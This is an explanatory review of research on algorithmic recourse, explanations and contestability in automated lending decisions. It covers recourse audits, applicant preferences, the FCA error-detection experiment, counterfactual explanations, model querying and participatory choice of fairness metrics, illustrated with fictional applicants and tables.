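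The versions had nearly the same error rates, but some gave recourse to everyone and others did not. Among people who had recourse, the median change needed to reverse the decision rose from 20 to 39 percentile points. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore have denied some people recourse without noticing.

The audit also showed that the obstacle was an input recording whether a customer had ever defaulted, which no customer could change. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that people could recover by paying on time.

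In a second test, they trained one model on a full set of borrowers and another on the same set without anyone under 35. Lenders often have little data on young adults, who struggle to get the loans that would produce it. Both models approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 14 percentile points under the first model and 66 under the second.

A third test used 1,000 German loan applications and a model that did not use gender. The difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk. A rater who compared a rejected man with a rejected woman would have seen equal treatment.

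These results support a requirement for the rule as a whole, for example that every rejected applicant must be able to get approved through a feasible change below a set level of difficulty. The limit is essential because a lender could otherwise comply by telling someone who earns $50,000 to earn $1 million. The requirement can reduce accuracy, since facts that people cannot change, including old defaults, may help to predict repayment. On one dataset, Ustun and colleagues found models that gave everyone recourse and performed almost as well as the best one, but another lender might have to give up more accuracy.

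An audit is also only as good as its list of feasible changes and its measure of how hard they are for applicants to make. *RecourseBench* (2026) compares 27 methods of finding recourse on measures such as whether the suggested change works, how far it moves the applicant's data and how long the software takes. A change that moves the data only slightly can still be hard for the applicant to make.

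### Which changes does a person find easier?

People differ a great deal in which changes they would rather make. Comparisons are useful for learning these preferences because an applicant may know whether she would rather borrow less or earn more, even if she cannot say that borrowing less is 2.7 times easier.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, proposed asking people which of two inputs, such as income and number of bank accounts, is harder to change. They fit the Bradley-Terry model to the answers to score how hard each input is to change. Their software then summarises the changes that groups of rejected applicants could make, so that a lender can check, before releasing its model, whether one group would have to do more than another.

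Some of those questions are silly, as when neither input can be changed. In *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), the same researchers ask people to choose between complete plans instead. They also prove that ranking the changes from easiest to hardest is not enough to determine which plan a person is likely to find easier. Suppose an applicant ranks borrowing less as easiest, followed by moving house, earning more and getting older. One plan combines the first and last changes, and another combines the middle two. If the model gives the four changes strengths of 10, 3, 2 and 1, there is a 55% chance that she finds the first plan easier. If the strengths are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the chance is 32%, although the ranking is the same.

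Their formula averages the comparisons between the changes in one plan and those in the other. Adding an easy change to a hard plan therefore raises the average and makes the plan look easier, even though the applicant would have more to do. Their simulations only compared plans of equal length, so they did not reveal this problem. They also generated the answers from the model they were trying to recover, so no real person's preferences were involved.

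Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested the method on people in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They first asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two ways of reversing each of 20 loan rejections. The workers picked the smaller change in the data only 64% of the time. The researchers' own guesses about which inputs were hard to change matched even fewer of the choices, 36%. One worker would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

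In the main study, 41 people in the US imagined themselves in 25 rejections and chose between two plans for each. The researchers used the answers to calculate how hard different changes would be for each participant. In a second session, each participant saw 15 new rejections, with one plan that was easier for them by this measure and another that changed the data less. They chose the easier plan 80.2% of the time.

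This is the best evidence that comparisons can contribute to recourse, and each participant gave only 25 answers. But the participants came largely from student mailing lists and personal contacts, the loan data were invented and had just five inputs, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

Participants also had limits that could not be expressed as costs. One refused any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching that score would take years of on-time payments. Another said that raising income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. The researchers built a model that first removes plans beyond a person's limits and then picks the least costly one left. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they had derived it from the same interviews, so it may predict other people's choices less well. They add that a real applicant could state such limits, so a lender would not need to infer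 them.

### Stating preferences directly

Other researchers let applicants state their preferences from the start. In Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu's *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023), an applicant divides the total effort among numerical inputs, sets limits on each, and ranks yes-or-no changes such as finding a guarantor. In the paper's example, three people submit identical applications and are all rejected. A standard method gives them the same advice, while the paper's method adapts the advice to each person's preferences.

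| | Loan term | Amount | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 30 months | $8,072 | no |
| Standard advice for all three | 25 months | $5,669 | yes |
| Prefers a shorter term, can find a guarantor | 20 months | $7,372 | yes |
| Prefers a shorter term, has no guarantor | 10 months | $6,472 | no |
| Prefers a smaller loan, can find a guarantor | 27 months | $5,272 | yes |

Yetukuri and colleagues also asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank that had rejected them. Sixty per cent wanted to influence the bank's suggestions by scoring the possible changes, and 30% wanted several lists to choose from. The other 10% wanted a single list or some other arrangement. This was one question to a small group from a mailing list, and the respondents had not tried any of the options. The result suggests that people want a say in the advice, but it doesn't show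 that scoring is the best way to give them one.

*GAM Coach* (2023) went further by letting people use such a tool. The software shows a rejected applicant five plans. She can rate how hard each input is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible", set limits, and ask for new plans. Marking an input "very easy" divides the penalty for changing it by ten, and marking it "impossible" removes it from consideration. The study used data from LendingClub, a lending website, and asked 41 Mechanical Turk workers to pretend that a lender had rejected them.

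Thirty-three participants settled on plans that reflected their stated preferences, and eight chose from the plans that the tool offered everyone. They took less than nine minutes on average. Participants had marked the size of the loan as very easy to change for six of the chosen plans and as impossible to change for nine, so no single set of assumptions about how hard each change is could suit both groups.

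The study had no control group, so some participants might have been just as happy with a longer list of standard plans. Seven participants also reported advice that made no sense, such as asking for $13 more to get approved. They had found faults in the rule by looking at recourse, and a lender could act on such reports.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) tailors recourse plans to individual preferences on loan data, but the researchers had no feedback from real users and generated the preferences at random.

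Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to tailor its advice to her, and that collecting this information would invade her privacy. Asking her to choose from a list of plans is less intrusive, since she can take a sick parent into account without telling the lender. But she still has to trust the lender's list. The lender could use it to steer her towards a loan at a high interest rate and leave out the changes that would earn her a lower one.

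Preferences also cannot add options that the rule does not allow. Under Rule B, Ben's only plan is to wait, so he has no other plan to compare it with.

### Reactions to advice that people can act on

*Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people value this kind of advice. Its 138 participants imagined that AI systems at five banks had rejected their application for a home loan. One bank gave no reason. Two named a factor, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The last two said the applicant would have a better chance with either 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan.

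On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the decision about one point fairer with any explanation than with none. Advice on what to change raised that rating by 0.32 points more than naming a factor did, but raised the rating of the procedure's fairness by only 0.10 points more.

Participants thought advice to borrow less would be easier to act on than advice to earn more. But the bank that suggested a smaller loan appealed to them less, perhaps because they had imagined needing the full amount. An applicant who asks for less may be approved, but she still won't get the amount she first applied for.

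The advice also contained more information than the factors alone, and Langer and Valera acknowledge that this could explain its higher ratings. The greater problem for a lender is that participants rated the advice without trying it, so a bank would have scored just as well if its advice did not help applicants get credit. The researchers expect people to react particularly badly if they follow advice and are rejected again, but their experiment could not test this.

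### Rules that change before the applicant returns

Recourse takes time, and lenders update their rules. If Ben spends a year cutting his debt payments to 40% of his income, but the lender lowers the limit in Rule A to 35% in the meantime, he still won't get the loan. He may also fall short of his goal and stop at 44%. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that people may carry out only part of a plan and then need a new one.

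Advice can stop working because people act on it. Suppose people who learn about the 40% limit meet it by moving debts to private loans that the credit bureau has no record of. If enough of them default, a model retrained on the records would reject people at 40%, including those who actually paid off their debts.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes the remedy a formal requirement. If a change would have led to approval under the original model, the updated model must also approve the applicant, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. In the example, the lender would meet this requirement if the newcomers had become as safe as other borrowers at 40%.

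One protection is to give applicants a margin. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) describes methods that look for changes that would still work if the model, or the change itself, turned out slightly different. The lender might tell Ben to aim for 37% instead of 40%, which would protect him against a small tightening of the rule. But he would have to cut his payments by $390 a month instead of $300, and the extra $90 would be unnecessary if the rule stayed the same.

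*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) moves some of that burden to the lender. When a lender updates its rule, it can look among equally accurate models for one that still approves the people who followed its earlier advice. The researchers could not always find a model that approved all of them. The protection also doesn't extend to other banks, which have made no commitment to Ben.

A lender could instead promise to honour its advice even if its model changes, a proposal that Barocas and colleagues credit to the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues. *GAM Coach* includes a way to record such a promise. The applicant downloads a receipt with her original data, the plan and a code that identifies the model. The bank signs the receipt digitally so that it cannot later deny having issued it, but a law or contract would still have to require the bank to honour the plan.

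Feedback on decisions could expose a broken promise if a reviewer saw Ben's receipt next to his second rejection, but by then Ben would have spent a year on the plan.

Promises cost lenders money when conditions worsen. Suppose the risk for people like Ben rises to 15% while they are paying off their debts. The lender would then expect to lose $2.20 on every $100, or $110 on a $5,000 loan, so honouring 1,000 promises would cost it $110,000. It could limit the cost by requiring that nothing else in the applicant's record gets worse and by setting an expiry date. A year might be long enough for Ben under Rule A, but the promise would have to last three years under Rule B.

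## Can feedback on decisions secure good explanations and a way to contest errors?

Recourse assumes that the lender was right to reject the applicant the first time. If a stranger's missed payment is in Ben's file, he should not have to spend a year paying off debts to get a loan he would have been given today if his file were accurate. He needs to find the error, prove it and have the lender reverse its decision.

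Other people's ratings cannot correct the mistake in Ben's file. A rater who reads the file has no reason to doubt the missed payment and will probably think the rejection reasonable. Ben can recognise that the payment was a stranger's, but if he can only mark the decision as unfair, retraining the model on his label will leave the missed payment in his file.

Feedback might help more if people gave it on explanations. A developer could ask them to rate explanations, or choose the better of two, and then use the kind they prefer. This would help applicants only if the explanations people prefer also help them notice mistakes.

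### Finding errors with four kinds of explanation

The best evidence comes from an FCA experiment in which Belton and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults recruited through Prolific to judge five fictional credit decisions each. Participants saw an applicant's profile, the outcome and an explanation, and imagined being the applicant. The researchers told them to treat the profile as accurate and warned that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. Participants then accepted or challenged the decision and earned money for each correct answer.

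One approval and one rejection were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful rejections, each with a different fault:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed that there was none.
- **Reliance on one input.** The algorithm rejected someone because of debt collection accounts alone. It ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of the available credit.
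- **An ignored input.** The algorithm took no account of an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The first described all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely. The third combined this list with the sources and averages. The fourth added the exact rule to the third, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

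The first column of figures in the table gives percentages of participants or answers, and the other columns give differences from the first in percentage points.

| | Data description | List of inputs | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
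| Challenged the ignored input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Listing the inputs helped participants slightly in catching wrong data, which only required comparing two records, but it made faults in the algorithm's logic harder to catch. The effect of the rule is clearest, because the last two explanations differ only in whether they include it. Adding the rule cut detection of the reliance on one input from 71% to 59%, and detection of the ignored input from 36% to 31%.

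Participants learned from the fuller explanations. About 85% of those who saw the rule could name the most important input, compared with 67% of those who saw the data description. But participants given the fuller explanations challenged the algorithm's faults less often.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. Suppose Eli, who has low debts and a two-year-old account, learns that under Rule B the lender accepts anyone whose oldest account is at least five years old. He can confirm that the lender applied the rule correctly, but this check will not prompt him to ask why his low debts did not count. They also suggest that extra information makes a simple error harder to spot. They did not design the experiment to test either idea.

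A general readiness to challenge does not explain the result for participants who saw the data description. Someone who challenged every rejection would have scored 80%, since three of the four rejections were wrong, but 94% of this group accepted the one correct rejection, about the same as in the other groups.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicants were fictional, so nobody could check whether they repaid. A participant who accepted the rejection of the applicant earning £280,000 may have had a defensible view of the risk. The wrong data was the only error that participants could verify directly.

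The experiment also had no group without an explanation, because the researchers thought asking people to judge decisions they knew nothing about would be uninformative. The results therefore show which explanations worked better than others, but not whether any worked better than no explanation.

### Satisfying and useful explanations

The fullest explanation produced the most missed errors, but 78% of the people who saw it called the information sufficient, compared with 62% for the data description. A lender that chose explanations by asking people whether they had been told enough might therefore select one that leads them to miss errors. This is an inference, since Belton and colleagues did not use participants' ratings to choose explanations. Choosing by confidence would have favoured the list of inputs, which also led to more missed errors than the data description.

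The same problem arises when people are asked to compare two explanations. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied explanations such as "Even if you asked for double the loan amount, you would still be accepted". People preferred a longer version that also named the reason, such as a good credit score. This preference is sensible, but it does not show that the longer version would help a customer notice if the bank had the wrong credit score.

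The team that compared human and automated lenders also studied how the amount of information affects people's opinions. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed rejected home loan applications, with one of four amounts of information, to 397 Prolific participants. The researchers measured informational fairness and trustworthiness on scales from 1 to 5, and asked what information was missing. The last column counts people who said nothing was missing or left the question blank.

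| Information about the rejection | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Named nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| the inputs and the applicant's data | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| also a ranking of the inputs | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

These results do not contradict the FCA's. In both studies, people were more satisfied when they had more information about how the system worked, but only the FCA asked them to find mistakes. Schoeffer's comparison with the no-explanation group is slightly confounded, because only that group was not told that the decision was automated.

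Some participants' comments show how an explanation can reassure people about something they might do better to challenge. The model used gender as an input, and many participants objected. Those who saw the inputs ranked by importance learned that gender came last of 11, and many then felt better about it. But US law bars lenders from using sex to judge creditworthiness, however little it counts. An American applicant reassured by the ranking might not challenge an unlawful rule.

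Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can recognize an untrustworthy system. They suggest testing this by giving people explanations of a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one. For the untrustworthy system, more information should ideally make people feel better informed and trust it less. If their trust rose instead, the explanations would be encouraging them to rely on a system they should doubt.

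In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) separated satisfaction from usefulness more directly. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice problems, a third received explanations that could improve their choices, a third received explanations that added no information, and the rest received none. All then did ten test problems without help.

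Participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. But on the test, those who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, and empty explanations worked no better than none. Participants who had received useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses than those who had received none, but their errors were not significantly smaller.

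An explanation can also be useful without being more satisfying. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a method that helped people without expertise detect a model's mistakes and judge its predictions faster. The method did not significantly change how helpful they found the explanations, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to adopt the method.

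Defenders of feedback can answer that developers could plant known errors in sample decisions and choose the explanation that helps people catch the most. Such a test would be a better guide than people's satisfaction with an explanation, and the FCA's experiment was in effect one. But someone has to decide beforehand which decisions are wrong, which is easier when a debt record is false than when an algorithm gives income too little weight.

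The lender would also have to know how common each fault is. Suppose 90% of its wrongful rejections come from wrong data and 10% from ignored inputs. At the FCA's detection rates, people would catch about 88% of the errors with the data description and 89% with the list of inputs. If the two faults were equally common, the figures would be about 72% with the data description and 67% with the list. Nobody could tell from applicants' ratings which mix of faults the lender had.

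### Justifying a model, changing a future decision and contesting a past one

An explanation that is useful for one purpose may be useless for another. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes. *Justification* concerns whether a lender should use a model at all, given its effects on everyone it assesses. *Recourse* concerns a future decision. *Contestability* concerns a past decision, which they define as contestable if the applicant has information on which to base a demand that the lender revoke it.

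If tests show that a model is right about 95 applicants in 100, the lender may have good reason to use it, but Ben could be one of the other five. Developers and lenders have to show that the model is reliable, and they have the data and expertise to do so. To contest his rejection, Ben has to find the error himself, although he knows much less about the model than the lender does.

Recourse and contestability also involve different relationships with the lender. An applicant who asks for recourse accepts the decision and wants advice, which the lender may be happy to give, while one who contests the decision suspects a mistake. The lender may prefer that nobody finds one, since admitting a mistake could damage its reputation or expose it to legal claims.

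According to Huang and Grote, a lender should start a review if the applicant's information shows a serious possibility of error, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Overturning the decision may take stronger evidence. For example, Ben's bank statements might justify a review of the missed payment while the lender waits for the credit bureau to confirm whose payment it was.

The difference between recourse and contestability matters for anyone who uses feedback to select explanations. Advice on recourse should mention things that an applicant can change, such as the size of the loan, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things that she cannot. If people choose the advice they would find easiest to follow, they will never choose "you would have been approved if you were a man". A system trained on their choices would learn to leave out the statement that a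 woman would most need in order to contest her rejection.

### What counterfactual explanations reveal about an error

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation would expose several kinds of error in a decision. They conclude that this depends on the type of error and on which of many true explanations the applicant receives.

If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she were a man, that can be enough for her to contest the decision as discrimination, because it shows that her sex made the difference. Indirect discrimination is harder to show. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. To make his case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his disorder had affected the result and was irrelevant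 to the work.

Several counterfactual explanations can be true at once. A lender might tell a rejected woman that she would have been approved with $3,000 more income, without mentioning that a man with her record would also have been approved. Both explanations would be true, but only the second would reveal discrimination. A lender that chooses what to disclose can therefore give accurate explanations that never reveal a fault in its decisions.

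Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Suppose a model rejects a Black woman and would also reject a white woman or a Black man with the same record, but would approve a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal the problem. If k characteristics should not affect the decision and each has one alternative value, there are 2^k − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

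A model may have learned a pattern that is accurate in general but wrong for a particular applicant. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him.

Ben could be in a similar position if he recently moved to the country after repaying loans abroad for ten years. If the lender told him that an older account would have led to approval, he could send his foreign records, provided he realised they were relevant and the lender was willing to consider them. If it told him only that lower debts would have done so, he might never mention the foreign loans.

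Feedback on a decision may not reveal that the decision was based on wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. Suppose the bank's limit is 40% and it has recorded 46%, but her true figure is 38%. If the bank tells her that she needed a ratio of 40% or less, she can work out that something is wrong. But the bank may also approve applicants who put down a larger deposit. If it tells her only that an extra $10,000 would have been enough, she may start saving and never discover the mistake.

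In this case, the bank could show Aisha the data it used and ask her whether they are correct. If they are not, it could correct them and run the application again. This would be simpler than giving her a better explanation, because she would not need to understand the model and nobody would need to predict which explanation she would find most useful.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation may expose a fault in the model without showing that the decision about the applicant was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove this for several common kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They start from intuitions that people might use to challenge a decision, for example that similar applicants should get the same result or that more income should not hurt an applicant's chances.

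Suppose Ben earns $36,000 a year, and an explanation shows that his estimated risk would rise if he earned $37,000. If more income should not increase risk, the model must be wrong at one or both incomes. But it may be right about Ben at $36,000 and overestimate the risk at $37,000. Such intuitions about how a model should behave may also be mistaken. For example, a lender can have good reason to reject a 17-year-old and approve an almost identical applicant aged 18, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

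Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence give the lender a reason, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They take the lender's cut-off as given, so an applicant who thinks the lender is too cautious would need a different argument.

The most straightforward way to contest a decision is to prove that the data were wrong. If Ben shows that the missed payment was not his, and the same model would approve him without it, the lender cannot defend the rejection without doubting its own model.

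Another kind is evidence that the lender never considered, such as Ben's foreign loans. The researchers prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model with less. In practice, the lender may have no model that can use foreign records, so Ben would have to persuade an employee that those records change his estimated risk enough to matter.

The third kind is disagreement among models that the lender has equal reason to trust. Suppose the lender could have chosen any of ten such models, and seven would reject Ben while three would approve him. If approval is right given his data, seven of the models are wrong, and if rejection is right, three are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him.

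This evidence is limited because the bound describes the choice of model and does not show which answer was wrong. If Ben should have been rejected, the seven models that rejected him made no mistake. The models' disagreement is a good reason for a person to review his case, but it does not seem enough to reverse the decision.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, also argues against giving consumers technical explanations. It cites studies that gave lawyers texts with the passages most relevant to an AI system's decision highlighted. The lawyers could see what had influenced the system, but highlighted passages are not the kind of argument, built from facts and evidence, that they would normally use to settle a case.

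Court records offer some support for the view that evidence matters more than explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in credit, employment, housing and other areas. Of the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Among people with evidence, the success rate was about the same whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, partly or not at all. Four people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

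These figures do not show that access to evidence caused the success. Lawyers may refuse cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to obtain documents, as Stewart acknowledges. Also, one researcher coded all the cases, and the group without evidence had only 11 completed cases. Still, an explanation alone would not be enough in court. A woman who knows she was rejected because of her debts cannot use that explanation to show that the lender calculated them incorrectly.

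### Letting applicants test the model

Huang and Grote propose letting a rejected applicant change parts of her application and see what the model would have decided, up to a fixed number of times, rather than giving her one explanation chosen by the lender. She could test whether her sex mattered, then her postcode, then a corrected debt figure. This makes it harder for the lender to show her only harmless explanations and lets her use facts about herself that she might not want to disclose.

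Each test compares two decisions, but the applicant uses the comparison to collect evidence that the model breaks an existing requirement, whereas feedback would teach the model her opinion. If her application succeeds when she changes only her sex, she has strong evidence of a violation, because lenders may not use sex. She may have no grounds for complaint if the only thing she changed was her income.

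Stewart makes a similar but more detailed proposal. Applicants would have 50 queries, including a standard set of 10 to 15 covering legally protected characteristics. The lender would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision, even if it had since updated the model. An applicant would have grounds for appeal if a change that should not matter, such as a different way of writing her name, turned a rejection into an approval or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The lender would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

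The limit on queries is a compromise. With unlimited queries, someone might reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people whose records were used to train it. But the fewer queries applicants have, the more likely they are to miss an important one.

Like detailed explanations, queries reveal simple rules more easily than complicated ones. If Ben knew that Rule A used only debt payments and that its cut-off was a whole percentage from 0 to 100, he could find the cut-off with at most seven of his 50 queries by halving the remaining range each time.

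Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows all his habits but cannot tell a doctor which one is causing his headaches. They suggest giving applicants summaries of how the model works and access to a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier disputes. A case worker might ask Ben whether he had ever borrowed abroad, which he would not have thought to bring up. This would cost more than an automated explanation, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

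A dishonest lender could program its system to recognise tests and behave well only during them, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests. Stewart therefore proposes unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test applications differently from real ones. The right to test a model would depend on oversight that an individual applicant could not provide.

### What people mean by contesting a decision

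Contesting a decision requires evidence and someone who will consider it and has the power to change the outcome. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied what people expect of this process by analysing 65 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals. The submissions responded to an Australian government paper on AI ethics that had proposed contestability as one of eight principles.

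Submitters disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. Many said that the right to contest a decision should be legally enforceable, and that a successful challenge should lead to a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation. They also expected the process to be clear, affordable and easy to use. Most imagined the procedures people already use to contest human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an appeal to an ombudsman, regulator or court.

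Many submissions treated an explanation as necessary because people have to understand a decision before they can judge whether to challenge it. This fits the results of Yurrita and colleagues, whose participants wanted both explanations and appeals. But the submissions gave little detail about what an explanation should contain.

Several submissions asked for a human reviewer, while others warned that reviewers can be biased, tired or complacent. National Australia Bank pointed out that a human remaking a decision may not reach the same answer each time. An appeal can therefore correct an error in one applicant's decision and create a new inconsistency. Suppose the lender rejects Ben and Dev because neither has a long enough credit history in the country. If both appeal with records of foreign loans, one reviewer may accept the records and another may refuse to consider them. The lender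 could prevent this by deciding in advance how foreign loans should count, but that would change the rule.

Lyons and colleagues caution that their sample does not represent the public. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, and people who are especially vulnerable to automated decisions were poorly represented. The submissions are better evidence of what organisations think an appeals process should include than of what rejected applicants would use.

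The submissions also recognised that individual challenges cannot expose every problem. One person can rarely see that a model treats a group unfairly or that its training data were flawed. Some submissions therefore proposed group legal actions, and others called for audits, continuing monitoring and independent oversight, so that the burden would not fall only on people already harmed.

Even a successful appeals process can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose a faulty formula overstates debt payments and leads the lender to reject 500 people it should have approved. If 2% of them appeal and win, the lender will correct ten decisions. The other 490 people will remain rejected unless someone notices that the ten cases have the same cause, fixes the formula and reruns every application it affected.

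## How can affected people help to set the rule itself?

An applicant who appeals disputes a decision made under a rule that someone else wrote. Affected people could also help to write the rule by choosing which inputs the lender may use, how it measures fairness and how large a gap between groups it may allow.

### Choosing fairness metrics

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people without AI training could choose fairness metrics for a credit model and then agree on them. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The researchers recruited 18 people, with an average age of 28, through public and university social media.

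Each participant first spent an hour with a program that explained eight metrics, using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 German credit applications. They could see each result as a chart, open the applications behind it, and change decisions to see how the result moved. They then ranked their three favourite metrics and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. Three metrics received nearly all the first choices:

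- Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which compares groups' approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as their savings or job.
- Six chose counterfactual fairness, the share of decisions that stay the same when only a characteristic such as gender changes.
- Five chose consistency, which measures how often similar applicants get the same decision.

Two of these people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody ranked the simple difference in approval rates first, though the researchers describe it as the most widely used metric in AI fairness research.

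The simple difference and the conditional version can lead to opposite conclusions about the same rule. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with savings and 30% of those without, whatever their sex, but more men than women have savings.

| Approved | With savings | Without savings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60 of 100 |
| Women | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40 of 100 |

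The overall gap is 20 percentage points, but there is no gap among people with the same savings. Supporters of the conditional metric thought that savings, employment and similar facts were legitimate reasons for different treatment. One participant disagreed, because age can affect a person's employment and credit history, so comparing only people with similar histories may hide a bias against young people.

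The nine people who put an individual metric first often said that group comparisons overlook differences between individuals. But five participants worried that the way the program calculated similarity could be biased.

Participants also disagreed about how much unfairness to allow. On average, they would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups, but answers ranged from zero to 30. For subgroups such as young women, the average accepted gap was 13 points. On the individual metrics, the average minimum score they wanted was 92.4%. Only two people set the same three thresholds, and those two preferred different metrics.

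### Negotiating in teams

The researchers then formed three teams of six, each with a mix of preferences, and asked every team to agree unanimously on how to measure fairness. One person did not attend, so 17 took part. Each team chose its own way of negotiating.

The first team voted, dropped the three least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, members agreed to use conditional parity for the model as a whole and counterfactual fairness when someone complained.

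In the second team, members took turns defending their choices, but nobody changed their mind. They tried to vote but would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually combined conditional parity with both individual metrics.

Two people did most of the arguing in the third team's debate. The team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second. This order may have depended on who attended, because three members had favoured counterfactual fairness and two conditional parity, and the absent member's first choice was conditional parity.

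All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics, so they didn't have to give any up. Their compromises may also be less strict than they appear. The program tested counterfactual fairness by changing the recorded characteristic and leaving the rest of the application unchanged, so a model that ignores gender would score 100% for gender. The lender in the savings example would therefore pass both of the first team's tests while approving men at 1.5 times the rate of women. The team might have accepted that, since the whole gap comes from savings, but nobody asked them about such a case.

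Eighteen volunteers cannot show what borrowers in general want, and three teams are too few to show which way of negotiating works best. The teams did not have to agree on thresholds, so a lender would still need to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. But the study shows that people with no training can give relevant reasons for a requirement on the whole rule, and that small groups can agree on one in about an hour.

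### Choosing the inputs

A lender could also ask a panel of applicants which inputs it should use. Suppose the panel considers whether the age of someone's oldest account should count. The lender's staff estimate that dropping this input would add 50 approvals for every 1,000 applicants, and that eight of those 50 people would default. If the lender lent each of the 50 people $100, it would earn $336 from the 42 who repaid and lose $480 on the eight who defaulted.

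A panel member who recently moved to the country, as Ben may have done, suggests accepting a record of three years' paid rent in place of an old account. The staff find that 30 of the 50 could show that record and that two of the 30 would probably default. If the lender approved these 30, it would earn $224 and lose $120, so it could approve more newcomers at a profit.

Nobody could have made this suggestion if the panel had only been able to mark rejections as fair or unfair. The estimates would be uncertain because they concern people the lender used to reject, so the lender could start with a small trial. It would also have to check whether the rent requirement excluded anyone else, such as people who live with relatives and pay no rent.

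### Publishing the points table

Instead of convening a panel, a lender or credit bureau can publish its rule and let anyone criticise it. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that once refused to disclose its factors and their weights, introduced a score with a public points table on March 17, 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria to get a total between 100 and 999, and shows consumers and companies the same number. Four of the criteria work as follows:

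| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (recently settled) | 264 (none) |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (15 years or more) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under three months) | 69 (20 years or more) |

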